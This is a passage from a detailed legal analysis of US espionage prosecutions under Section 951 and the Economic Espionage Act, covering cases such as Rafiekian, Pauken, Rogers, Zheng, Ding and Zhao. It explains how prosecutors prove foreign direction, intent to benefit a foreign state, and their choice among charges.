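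Prosecutors argued at trial that a person becomes an agent by being willing to do something a foreign government requests. The trial judge, Anthony Trenga, faulted them for not showing that Turkey had given instructions about the day-to-day work. The appeals court disagreed with both. Judge Wynn wrote that Congress put the word "request" in FARA but left it out of Section 951, so willingness to meet a request is not enough. But the foreign government need not supervise the details, because an agent can be like an independent contractor, who accepts an assignment and decides how to carry it out.

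Wynn also explained that a person does not become a foreign government's agent merely by acting in line with its interests, sharing its goals or privately pledging allegiance to it. The court held that an agreement to operate under foreign authority must be mutual, rejecting prosecutors' argument that a person could make one without the foreign government's participation. It declined to apply the law to "every wannabe emissary". An intermediary can pass on the instructions, provided they come from a foreign government or official.

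A writer who sends unsolicited essays to a Chinese ministry in the hope of being hired is not its agent. If an official then hires her and assigns the next subject, she probably becomes its agent, even if she chooses her own sources and working hours.

The evidence against Rafiekian was circumstantial. Prosecutors had no emails or phone calls between him and Turkish officials, and no bank records that traced the money to the Turkish government. They showed that he and Flynn had met Turkey's foreign minister in New York, where the minister talked only about Gulen. Alptekin afterwards reported "very specific expectations" from "their side", and Rafiekian promised to meet them. The firm also sent part of each payment it received from Alptekin back to his company, which suggested that he was taking a commission on someone else's money. Wynn held that a reasonable jury could infer Turkish direction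 from all this, and cited Heine's case, in which a court had found signs of a foreign government behind a series of evasions.

That was enough to reverse Trenga's judgment of acquittal, but it did not stop him from later ordering a new trial. A court reviewing an acquittal must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution, while a judge considering a new trial may weigh it himself. *Rafiekian* is therefore good authority on what "direction or control" means, but weak evidence that prosecutors can win and keep a conviction without a clear link to a foreign official.

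### Go-betweens with a false story

Section 951 is well suited to prosecuting go-betweens, who may never handle a secret themselves. Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, pleaded guilty under it in 2020. The résumés he collected were not defense information, and proving what each of his writers had known and whether each report contained anything protected would have been laborious. Yeo's own arrangement with Chinese intelligence was enough for the Section 951 charge. His false consultancy also shows why courts look at the whole relationship when they apply the commercial exception, since he advertised jobs and paid for written work as a real consultancy does.

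Pauken's case shows how prosecutors can establish a go-between's knowledge when the handler never admits to working for an intelligence service. Cooper (2026) reports in *A Reagan Republican's Son, Xi Jinping's Speechwriter, and a New Map* that Pauken understood that "Cathy" consulted for a think tank with ties to the Chinese government. According to the FBI affidavit quoted in *I would make the world's worst spy ever*, from the newsletter Too Simple, Cathy never explicitly told Pauken that she worked for the MSS, but he told agents that it was "obvious" and that he knew.

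Her conduct had given him plenty of reason to know. She taught him to delete or recall his messages after she had read them, and often sent his pay to his wife's bank accounts in China. In 2022 or 2023 she gave him what he took to be a lie-detector test, which think tanks do not normally give to journalists they commission to write reports. It had about ten questions, including whether he worked for the CIA.

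Pauken had also written reports for two people in China whom he knew as "Richard" and "William", who told him the reports went to Japan. The Justice Department says he "knew" that Cathy worked for the Chinese government and "believed" that Richard and William did. He had good reason to believe it. Cooper reports that the two men asked him to apply for a job at the State Department and tell them how the application was going, which a private client in Japan would have had little reason to want. The request alone did not show which government was behind it, but both men were in China, and Pauken had met them there in 2017 during the trade conflict with the United States.

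The story about Japan was also a weak legal defense. As Jeffress explains, Section 951 applies to agents of every foreign government, friendly or hostile, so a person who knowingly took orders from the Japanese government would also have to notify the Attorney General. The story would have helped Pauken only if he had thought the Japanese readers were private customers.

Other clients, from Wuhan, bought reports about technology and the US Department of Justice, and wanted Pauken to find an expert who could help them with cyber espionage. He told the FBI that their point of contact worked for state security.

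Because Pauken lived in China, prosecutors also had to show that he had acted in the United States. Writing and selling reports in Beijing would not have been enough. On his American trips, he gave assignments to possible sources and collected reports for Cathy. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in February 2026 he offered one of them, a political consultant, $10,000 to resume working for Cathy. The FBI monitored their meeting in a Washington hotel. He had earlier told agents he was "80 percent sure" that the consultant would provide classified information if hired by the Trump administration, although he said he had advised against it.

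Pauken's lawyer, Charles Burnham, described the offense as working for China without completing the required government forms. ABC News' *A US journalist sentenced to 2 years in federal prison* (2026) reports that Burnham told the Associated Press after the sentencing that the government had agreed in court that his client passed no classified information. Both statements are compatible with guilt under Section 951. But the missing notice was more than a formality, because an agent who reported Cathy's assignments to the Attorney General would have been of no further use to her. At the plea hearing, Burnham did not dispute Judge Leonie Brinkema's description of the material as nonpublic. On September 1, 2026, Pauken was sentenced to two years in prison and three years of supervised release, during which he may not travel overseas, according to the Justice Department's *American Citizen who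 Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026).

Prosecutors use the same charge for people who support an operation in other ways. Liren Lai and Yuance Chen helped arrange the California dead drop in exchange for national security information. According to the Justice Department, they were working for the MSS by May 2021. Chen gathered information about US military installations, and both men helped the MSS look for recruits in the armed forces. They were convicted of acting as foreign agents and conspiring to do so, and each received 30 months. A person who knowingly moves money at the MSS's direction can be guilty under Section 951 without knowing what the money is buying.

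### Objections to the law's breadth

Critics say that a law covering any act can apply to people Congress never meant it to reach. In his 2019 ruling for Rafiekian, Trenga wrote that the government's reading "fundamentally and substantially broadens" the intended reach of Section 951, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Judge Throws Out Foreign Agent Conviction of Former Michael Flynn Associate*. Bob Driscoll, a lawyer interviewed in McGlinchey's *Are You a Foreign Agent*, also calls the definition of an agent very broad, because it includes anyone acting under the direction or control of a government or a single official.

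Wynn notes that Congress revised the definition of an agent partly because of concerns that it was vague and overbroad. Congress added the exceptions in 1984 to address those concerns. A Senate report from the time explained that the law was not meant to cover routine commercial matters.

The courts have relied on those exceptions, and on the need for a mutual agreement, to limit the law's reach. Ji asked the Seventh Circuit to apply the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The court found no "grievous ambiguity" and declined. Its ruling answers the claim that the statute is unclear but does little to address the objection that its meaning is clear and too broad.

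The breadth is harder to accept because the defendant bears the burden on the commercial exception. An honest consultant with a foreign ministry as a client may have to persuade a jury that the business was legitimate. Trenga had ruled that prosecutors must disprove the exception, which would have given such people more protection. The Fourth Circuit replied that prosecutors would then often have to prove crimes they had not charged, and that agents would be encouraged to disguise their work as sales. The second point is persuasive for online recruitment, because false consultancies already do this.

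Section 951 charges can also raise free speech concerns. In the Dumeisi case, the Seventh Circuit said that a person could not be convicted solely for publishing an article, but could be liable for publishing it at a foreign government's behest without giving notice. Eileen Wang, a former mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty under Section 951 in 2026 to spreading Chinese propaganda through a supposed news website. Her case involved neither secrets nor recruitment, and would have fit a FARA charge just as well.

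Juries provide some check. In November 2022, a jury acquitted Tom Barrack, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, whom prosecutors had accused of advocating for the United Arab Emirates and giving its officials information and advice. The hard cases tend to be like his, where the defendant has known dealings with foreign officials but denies taking orders from them. Ji had much less reason to complain of unfair surprise, given his encrypted file of "test questions". But concealment is not an element of the offense, so someone who works openly for a foreign government without giving notice must rely on an exception or the prosecutor's restraint.

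## Charging economic espionage

The Espionage Act and Section 951 may not cover an employee who copies a company's commercial designs on his own initiative, but the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 does. Its Section 1831 carries up to 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign state. Prosecutors had several setbacks with this charge in 2026. In February, a jury acquitted a former Federal Reserve adviser of conspiring to commit economic espionage. In July, the Justice Department dropped a case against Chinese state-owned companies mid-trial, and in August a judge threw out a Google engineer's seven convictions.

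### Trade secrets and foreign benefit

A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that has economic value because other people do not know it. Prosecutors usually prove those steps by showing how the company guarded its files. In the case of Google engineer Linwei Ding, the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists security guards, badge readers, logs of file transfers and a confidentiality agreement that every employee had to sign.

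The Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction that federal judges in the western states can adapt, divides the offense into two elements. The defendant must have intended or known that his actions would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. He must also have knowingly stolen, copied or sent a trade secret without permission, or received or kept one he knew was stolen. Downloading a file can be enough, even if it never leaves the country.

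A foreign instrumentality is an organization "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". A ministry clearly qualifies, but a private company qualifies only if it has one of these ties to a foreign government. A foreign agent is an officer, employee or other representative of a foreign government. Unlike in Section 951, where "agent" refers to the defendant, the agent here is someone who would gain from the theft.

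An officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) who poses as a consultant is a foreign agent. To convict an engineer who sells him a design of economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the engineer intended the sale to benefit a foreign government or agent, or knew that it would. A convincing cover identity may keep the engineer from knowing.

Such an engineer can still be guilty of ordinary trade secret theft under Section 1832, which requires no link to a foreign state. The table summarizes the wording of both sections, which Judge Nardini (2024) sets out in *United States v. Zheng*.

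| | Section 1831 | Section 1832 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to gain | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of gain | Any, including strategic, tactical or reputational | Economic |
| State of mind about the gain | Intent or knowledge | Intent |
| Injury to the owner | Not an element | The defendant must intend it or know it will happen |
| Link to commerce | Not an element | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it |
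| Maximum | 15 years | 10 years |

Section 1832 carries the lighter penalty but has requirements that Section 1831 lacks, including a connection between the trade secret and something for sale. Someone who steals a government body's economic forecasts for a foreign ministry might therefore violate only Section 1831. In most corporate cases both sections apply, and prosecutors can charge the same theft under each. If they fail to prove foreign benefit, the Section 1832 charge can survive.

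Prosecutors who charge an attempt or a conspiracy do not have to prove that the information was a trade secret, because guilt depends on what the defendant believed. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, it is enough that the conspirators agreed to take information they reasonably believed to be a trade secret and did so for the benefit of a foreign government or instrumentality. Agents can therefore let a suspect take harmless documents. Yanjun Xu, the MSS officer who paid Ji Chaoqun, was convicted on attempt and conspiracy counts.

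### John Rogers and the hotel-room "classes"

Of the economic espionage cases that reached a verdict in 2026, John Rogers's most closely matched the recruitment method in the Five Eyes bulletin. Rogers, who has a doctorate in economics, was a senior adviser in the international finance division of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2010 to 2021. The Justice Department's *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted* describes the charges a grand jury brought in January 2025. His contacts allegedly worked for Chinese intelligence and posed as graduate students at a Chinese university. Rogers met them in hotel rooms in China, supposedly to teach "classes", and allegedly gave them confidential information.

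According to the indictment, this information included economic data sets, briefing books for the Federal Reserve's governors, deliberations about tariffs on China, and details of the committee that sets US interest rates. Rogers allegedly emailed the material to his personal account or printed it before he traveled. In 2023, after leaving the Federal Reserve, he received about $450,000 as a part-time professor at a Chinese university.

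A central bank's briefing books are unusual trade secrets because the bank does not compete for customers. Prosecutors argued that the books had economic value as long as they stayed secret. China held about $816 billion of US government debt in October 2024, and advance knowledge of an interest-rate decision would help it choose when to buy or sell. The Justice Department compared trading on that knowledge to insider trading.

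The indictment had two counts, conspiracy to commit economic espionage and making false statements. The false statements count arose from a February 4, 2020, interview with the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who investigates misconduct there. Investigators asked Rogers whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Federal Reserve, and he answered, "Never."

On February 3, 2026, after two days of deliberation, a jury in Washington acquitted Rogers of the conspiracy and convicted him of the false statement, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026) reported. Because he had pleaded not guilty, the jury had to consider every element of the conspiracy: whether he and at least one other person had agreed to take Federal Reserve information without authorization, whether they believed it was a trade secret, whether they meant to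 benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled, and whether one of them had taken a step to carry out the plan. The jurors gave no reasons for acquitting him, and their reasons may have differed.

For the false-statement count, prosecutors had to show only that Rogers knowingly told investigators something untrue that mattered to their inquiry. They did not have to prove that the information was a trade secret or that anyone in China was meant to benefit from it. The two verdicts are consistent because a person can lie about sharing restricted documents without having conspired to steal trade secrets for a foreign state.

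Judge Dabney Friedrich sentenced Rogers in July 2026 to 38 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 60 months, the usual maximum for a false statement. The Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced* describes the government's case in more detail. Rogers met a man called Hummin Lee at a conference in China in 2017, rather than online. Prosecutors called Lee an intelligence operative who told Rogers which information to collect. They said Rogers removed classification markings from documents before emailing them to himself, and knew that Lee was writing reports for the Chinese government. Rogers received university posts, money and help with his new wife, and told investigators that he "owed everything" to Lee.

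When Rogers was sentenced, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said he had spent years passing information to "Chinese spies" and had lied again under oath at the trial. But the jury had convicted him only of lying and acquitted him of the conspiracy. Neither verdict proves whether Lee was a genuine academic or a spy.

Rogers's indictment also included no ordinary theft charge for the jury to consider. A Section 1832 charge would have been awkward to add because prosecutors would have had to connect the Federal Reserve's internal papers to a product or service in commerce.

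### Xiaoqing Zheng and benefit without direction

Zheng, an engineer at General Electric's power division in Schenectady, New York, designed seals for steam turbines. From about 2016 he helped start two companies in China to make turbine seals, one of them with his nephew, Zhaoxi Zhang. He also took GE files on turbine technology. In March 2022 a jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage.

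On appeal, Zheng argued that prosecutors had to prove "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". The phrase comes from a 1996 statement by senators managing the bill, who wrote that enforcement agencies should not apply Section 1831 to foreign corporations without evidence of such activity. In the comment on its model instruction, the Ninth Circuit still tells judges to use the instruction when there is evidence of such activity, which makes the activity sound like a condition of the offense.

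The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the argument in August 2024. Judge Nardini pointed out that the statute mentions a foreign government only as the recipient of the benefit the defendant has in mind, and does not require that government to do anything. He read the senators' statement as a concern about foreign companies with no real tie to a state, which Congress had addressed by defining "foreign instrumentality". At most, the statement was advice to prosecutors about which cases to bring. Under Section 1831, he wrote, "a volunteer spy is just as guilty" as a recruited one. This is the biggest difference from Section 951, which does not cover a volunteer whom no foreign government has accepted.

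Prosecutors still had to prove what Zheng intended or knew, and they had a good deal of evidence. A political scientist, Cheng Chen, testified that China's five-year plan for the period made aircraft engines and industrial gas turbines a priority, and that local governments were expected to help carry it out. Zheng's papers cited the plan. His computer held an application to provincial officials for about 620 million yuan and 130 mu of land (roughly 21 acres) for a factory project that would "fill a gap in China".

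Zheng's messages with his nephew, Zhang, showed that the officials were interested. In March 2016 Zhang wrote that the governor was coming to visit the company, and in August he wrote that a provincial committee had approved an investment of 50 million. In January 2017 Zheng drafted a progress report in which he thanked local leaders for their support. His companies also negotiated research agreements with two public universities and an institute belonging to a state-owned engine maker.

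In the first theft that Nardini describes, in June 2017, Zheng encrypted drawings of turbine blades, hid them in a picture of bamboo shoots and emailed the picture from his GE account to his personal one. In August and September he sent GE files to Zhang in China and told him to delete everything after downloading it. GE later installed monitoring software on Zheng's computer. In July 2018 the software recorded him hiding 40 files in a picture of a sunrise, which he sent to himself under the subject line "nice view". He flew to China the next day.

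Nardini held that a reasonable jury could find an intended benefit to either China's government or foreign instrumentalities. The stolen designs would benefit the government by helping Zheng's companies do what it wanted done. They would also benefit the universities and the engine institute, which qualified as foreign instrumentalities. Jurors could even find that Zheng's own companies qualified, because local governments had sponsored them. Zheng also hoped to make money, but Nardini saw no conflict between that and intending to benefit China.

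China's national plans cover most advanced industries, so almost anyone who steals technology to start a business there could be said to help carry one out. Zheng's dealings with officials are better evidence than these plans, because he asked the officials for money, reported to them and told them how his work would serve their policy.

The verdict was also narrower than the appeals court's language might suggest. The jury acquitted Zheng on four counts and could not agree on seven others, so it did not convict him of any completed theft. The conspiracy count did not require prosecutors to prove that the files were actually trade secrets. D'Agostino, the trial judge, sentenced him to 24 months.

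### Linwei Ding and the timing of intent

Linwei Ding dealt with real technology companies in China under his own name. No one recruited him using a cover identity, and prosecutors did not say that an intelligence officer had approached him. His case still matters here because a judge had to decide how much evidence of foreign benefit is enough when a defendant steals secrets and only later looks for a state customer.

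Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centers that train large AI models. According to the indictment, he began copying confidential files on May 21, 2022. He pasted their contents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid detection. By the spring of 2023 he had taken more than 1,000 files, including designs for Google's own AI chips.

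Weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent the following winter in China and helped the company raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI computing clusters. That November he circulated a document to colleagues stating that they had experience with Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

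Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the economic espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria refused in June 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. Like the Second Circuit, he held that the law does not require state sponsorship. He also held that it does not require disclosure, because the offense depends on what the thief intends or knows.

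Chhabria thought an internal Zhisuan memo was enough to support the charge because it showed that the company was marketing its services to public universities and city governments. He was more doubtful about prosecutors' claim that Ding meant to benefit China's government by advancing its national goals for AI. He said they would have to prove that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government itself, not just the country or his own finances.

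The trial lasted 11 days. Ding's lawyer argued in closing that the documents did not meet the definition of a trade secret, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. On January 29, 2026, after deliberating for three hours, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, with one count of economic espionage and one of theft for each of the seven categories of secrets.

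The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the evidence of foreign benefit. Ding mentioned China's AI policies in presentations to investors. He applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Prosecutors also said he intended to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

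Ding made the uploads between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies began in September 2023. Everything the indictment lists to show an intended benefit to China's government dates from November or December of that year. A plan that a thief forms five months after the theft does not satisfy Section 1831 unless it is evidence of what he already intended at the time of the theft.

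At a June 2026 hearing, prosecutor Casey Boome argued that a jury could find that Ding, a former Google engineer, had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022 and later carried out that plan. Judge Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding had this intent when he made the uploads (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*).

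Prosecutors also relied on December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own laptop, less than two weeks before he resigned. By then there was evidence that he was interested in state customers. Molly Priedeman, another prosecutor, argued that the uploads and the download were different means of committing the same crime. Chhabria replied that the theft had been complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was a separate theft.

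This second argument might have worked if prosecutors had made it at trial. The Ninth Circuit's instruction lists downloading a secret and possessing one known to be stolen among the acts that can make up the offense. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the government "could have cured it with a few sentences" to the jury. But a court cannot uphold a conviction on an accusation the jurors were never asked to consider.

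In mid-June, Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. On June 29, he upheld the theft convictions and deferred the question of foreign benefit. On August 20, he entered a judgment of acquittal on the seven economic espionage counts. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quotes him as calling the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence of an element of the crime.

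Chhabria had other concerns besides timing, according to passages quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to hand trade secrets to an official. Even the evidence from September to December 2023 suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

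The timing is the stronger basis for the ruling. A person who plans to sell a government an AI supercomputer presumably knows that the government will benefit from it, and the Second Circuit had already held that a profit motive is compatible with an intent to benefit a state. Chhabria's distinction makes more sense as a comment on how vague Ding's plans were. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of foreign benefit.

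The order of events was different in Zheng's case and in that of Ji Wang, whom a jury in western New York convicted in November 2025. Wang had worked for the glass and fiber company Corning on a project, partly funded by the Pentagon's research agency, to develop optical fibers for high-powered lasers. According to the Justice Department's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*, he stole hundreds of files around July 1, 2016. He had applied for a Chinese government talent award ten days earlier, and since at least 2014 he had been negotiating with Chinese government bodies for tens of millions of dollars to start a fiber business in which they would have owned shares.

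| Defendant | Dealings with Chinese state bodies | Thefts | Outcome on economic espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng | State talent program from 2012; local officials from 2016 | June 2017 to July 2018 | Conspiracy conviction upheld on appeal |
| Wang | Negotiations from at least 2014; talent application in June 2016 | July 2016 | Jury convicted him on two counts and an attempt |
| Ding | Evidence of interest from September 2023 | May 2022 to spring 2023 | Judge acquitted him after guilty verdicts |

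Wang's business plans also made the benefit to the state unusually explicit, so prosecutors did not have to infer from a national policy that the government would want the fibers. In one plan, he told a Chinese government body that the fibers could be installed on tanks and might decide a battle.

Ding's seven theft convictions did not depend on any of this. Section 1832 required an intended economic benefit to someone other than Google, who could be Ding himself or his company. Chhabria sentenced him on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison. Ding was appealing his conviction by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

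The government could also have appealed the acquittal. The ban on double jeopardy normally makes an acquittal final, but there is an exception when a judge acquits after a jury has found the defendant guilty. Sidley's *Back Before the Fifth Circuit* (2026) explains that the government can appeal if winning would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. Prosecutors did this in Rafiekian's case. In August they did not say whether they would do so in Ding's. There has been no public report of a government appeal since, and the usual deadline is 30 days.

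### Charging the company that receives the secrets

Prosecutors have also tried to convict the Chinese companies that were supposed to receive stolen secrets. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) recounts the longest attempt, against the state-owned Pangang Group and three subsidiaries. The case concerned DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, and that he recruited DuPont employees to steal the process and supplied it to the companies under contracts worth about $28 million. A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and he was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

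Convicting the companies was much harder. Prosecutors charged them in 2012, but for years could not serve them with a valid summons, because the companies had no US agent or address. The federal rules changed in 2016, partly as a result. The companies then claimed the immunity from prosecution that foreign states have.

The Pangang companies' claim to immunity depended on two different definitions of an instrumentality. The Economic Espionage Act includes any organization that a foreign government substantially sponsors or controls, while the courts have read the law on state immunity to require direct majority ownership. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that the companies did not meet the stricter test, and in 2025 it rejected a further claim to immunity under judge-made law. A theft can therefore count as economic espionage because of a company's ties to a foreign government, even if those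 ties do not entitle the company to the government's immunity.

The trial began on July 7, 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dismissed the charges with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again. It gave no reason. Sidley points to the difficulty of proving conduct that crossed borders and went back decades, but the dismissal does not show whether that was the cause.

In an earlier case, Judge Maxine Chesney tried the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua without a jury and acquitted it of conspiracy and economic espionage. Her one-page order gave no reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*. State ownership made the company an obvious foreign instrumentality, but prosecutors still had to prove the rest of the offense.

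## Choosing among the charges

A person who sells secrets to someone posing as a consultant may break several laws. An engineer who sends Navy radar drawings to a Chinese officer could be guilty of espionage, acting as an unregistered agent and stealing a trade secret, but prosecutors may be able to prove only one. They generally choose the most serious charge the evidence supports, then add others in case that one fails.

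### From the evidence to a charge

Prosecutors start with what the target passed. They look to the Espionage Act for closely held defense information and to the trade-secret laws for a company's secrets. If the material was neither, or investigators never recovered it, prosecutors can still consider Section 951, which does not depend on the information.

Prosecutors then look at where the defendant acted. Section 951 covers only acts in the United States, which is why prosecutors needed evidence from Pauken's American trips. The Espionage Act has no such limit, but a federal trial must normally take place in a district connected to the crime. Mallory's trial judge left his conspiracy conviction in place but threw out two other guilty verdicts, for delivering documents and attempting to deliver them, because prosecutors had not tied those acts to the Virginia district where they tried him.

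The choice of charges also depends on what the defendant knew about who he was working for. A defendant who honestly believed he was working for a private client in Singapore may not be guilty of acting as an unregistered agent or of economic espionage, but he could still have violated Section 793 by willfully sending the client a defense document.

To prove espionage, prosecutors may have to discuss information in court to show that it was secret and potentially damaging, but some evidence is too sensitive to show a jury. The *National Security* chapter of the Justice Manual, the Justice Department's internal rulebook, requires the agency that classified the information to approve its use, even in grand jury proceedings. The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) offers some protection at trial. If that is not enough, prosecutors may prefer a charge they can prove with bank records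 and unclassified messages.

Finally, prosecutors consider the penalty. The Justice Department's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing*, which Attorney General Pamela Bondi issued on February 5, 2025, tells them to pursue the "most serious, readily provable offense" unless the facts are unusual. It ranks offenses by whether they carry the death penalty, by their mandatory minimum sentences and by the sentences the guidelines recommend. Section 794 would usually rank first, but prosecutors have some discretion in deciding whether an offense is "readily provable." A charge carrying life in prison may not qualify if it depends on a manual whose secrecy is doubtful, while a ten-year charge supported by the defendant's own messages probably does.

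| | Espionage Act | Section 951 | Section 1831 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Closely held national defense information | None required; public information can be enough | Trade secrets |
| Link to a foreign state | Section 794: delivery to a foreign government, its agents or its citizens. Section 793: not always required | Agreement to act under a foreign government's or official's direction or control | Intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
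| Place of conduct | United States or abroad | United States | United States; also abroad if the thief is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if some act took place in the United States |
| Maximum sentence | Section 793: 10 years. Section 794: life, or death in limited cases | 10 years | 15 years |
| Commonest weakness | Proving that the information was secret and potentially damaging | Proving that a foreign official gave the direction | Proving that the thief had a foreign state in mind at the time |

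### Supporting and fallback charges

Prosecutors can charge conspiracy even if the plan failed, without proving that any secret reached a foreign officer. But an undercover FBI agent cannot be the only person who agreed to the plan with the defendant, because the agent does not intend to commit the crime.

The Espionage Act and the economic espionage law have their own conspiracy provisions, which carry the same maximum sentences as the completed crimes. Section 951, the law against acting as an unregistered agent, has none, so prosecutors use the general conspiracy law, Section 371, which has a five-year maximum. They did so in the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2022) of four people in New Jersey. Yuanjun Tang, a naturalized citizen living in Queens, later pleaded guilty to the same kind of conspiracy, according to the Justice Department's *Queens Man Pleads Guilty To Participating In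 A Conspiracy*. A defendant who makes such a plea faces half the maximum sentence for violating Section 951 itself.

The jury convicted Rogers only of making a false statement. That charge requires no proof of what the information was worth or who received it, but prosecutors can bring it only if the defendant agreed to talk and then lied.

Obstruction charges can cover a defendant who says nothing but destroys evidence. Lu Jianwang, who helped set up an unofficial Chinese police station in New York, deleted his WeChat messages with contacts in China. In May 2026 a jury convicted him of obstruction and of acting as an unregistered agent but acquitted him of conspiracy, according to Pickard (2026), in *Foreign Agent Crackdown Continues*. The jurors evidently treated conspiracy as a separate question, even though a co-defendant had already pleaded guilty.

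Export-control charges are useful when technical data has left the country without a license. As in Wei's case, they give prosecutors a substantial alternative if the jury doubts that the data was national defense information.

When the secrets belong to a company, prosecutors usually fall back on theft of trade secrets under Section 1832, the charge that survived in Ding's case. It can bring a much longer sentence than Ding's. The Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* reports that Chenguang Gong, an engineer, received 46 months for stealing technology developed for the US government to detect nuclear missile launches. That is nearly twice what Zheng received for conspiring to commit economic espionage.

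### Wenheng Zhao and the bribery charge

When the target is a public official, prosecutors can charge bribery in place of all three main charges. Agents arrested Wenheng Zhao, a petty officer at Naval Base Ventura County in California, in August 2023, at the same time as Wei. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Navy Servicemembers Arrested for Transmitting Military Information*, Zhao's handler posed as a maritime economic researcher who wanted information for investment decisions.

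According to the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Wenheng Zhao* (2023), Zhao sent a diagram from a large Pacific exercise, 12 photographs of screens showing orders for training exercises, and five photographs of electrical plans for a radar storage site in Okinawa. In October 2022 he sent another 16 files. The agreement describes the diagram as controlled unclassified information, which agencies must still protect, and the electrical plans as marked unclassified and for official use only.

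Zhao pleaded guilty to taking a bribe and conspiring to do so. Neither offense requires a link to a foreign state. For bribery, prosecutors had to prove that he was a public official, that he accepted something of value for violating his official duty, and that he did so corruptly, meaning he intended the payment to influence him. His duties included protecting controlled unclassified information, so selling it violated his official duty whether or not it counted as national defense information.

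Zhao's beliefs about the buyer mattered much less than they would have in an espionage case. Patricia Donahue, the magistrate judge who denied him bail, said his conduct showed disregard for orders even if he did not know the buyer was an intelligence officer. According to Courthouse News' *Former US Navy sailor gets 27 months for selling military info*, Zhao told the FBI that he had asked his contact why the study was secret.

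| | Zhao | Wei |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2021 to at least May 2023 | February 2022 to August 2023 |
| Payments | At least $14,866 | More than $12,000 |
| Material | Exercise plans and orders, radar-site plans, pictures of restricted areas | About 60 manuals, thousands of pages in all; ship locations and defects |
| Evidence of knowledge | Questioned the secrecy; hid the contact and deleted evidence | Called it espionage within eight days; hid the contact and deleted evidence |
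| Conviction | Guilty plea to conspiracy and bribery | Jury verdict on espionage, export and conspiracy counts |
| Maximum | 20 years | Life |
| Sentence | 27 months | 200 months |

The two men spied for similar periods and earned similar amounts. Zhao sold exercise plans that gave the location and timing of naval movements, information that seems at least as sensitive as a ship's maintenance manual. But Wei supplied far more material, the evidence that he knew what he was doing was stronger, and he did not plead guilty. These differences justify a longer sentence for Wei, but probably not one more than seven times as long as Zhao's.

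Much of the remaining difference between Zhao's and Wei's sentences comes from the charge. Zhao's plea agreement started from level 14 on the federal sentencing guidelines' scale of seriousness, which corresponds to 15 to 21 months for a first offender before any adjustments. The guideline for Section 794 starts at level 37, or 210 to 262 months. Before either judge ruled, prosecutors had asked for 37 months for Zhao and 22 years for Wei. Zhao's judge, Gary Klausner, rejected an argument that Zhao had obstructed the investigation, but refused the defense's request for a 12-month sentence.

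Zhao pleaded guilty to every charge against him, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Service Member Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Sensitive U.S. Military Information*, so prosecutors did not drop an espionage count to get his plea. They have not explained why they didn't charge him with espionage. Different regional offices handled Zhao's and Wei's cases, but Adam Barry, a national security lawyer from Washington, worked on both. Wei's manuals were apparently unclassified too, so the markings on Zhao's documents do not explain much. The more likely reason is that prosecutors had weaker evidence of what Zhao understood about his contact.

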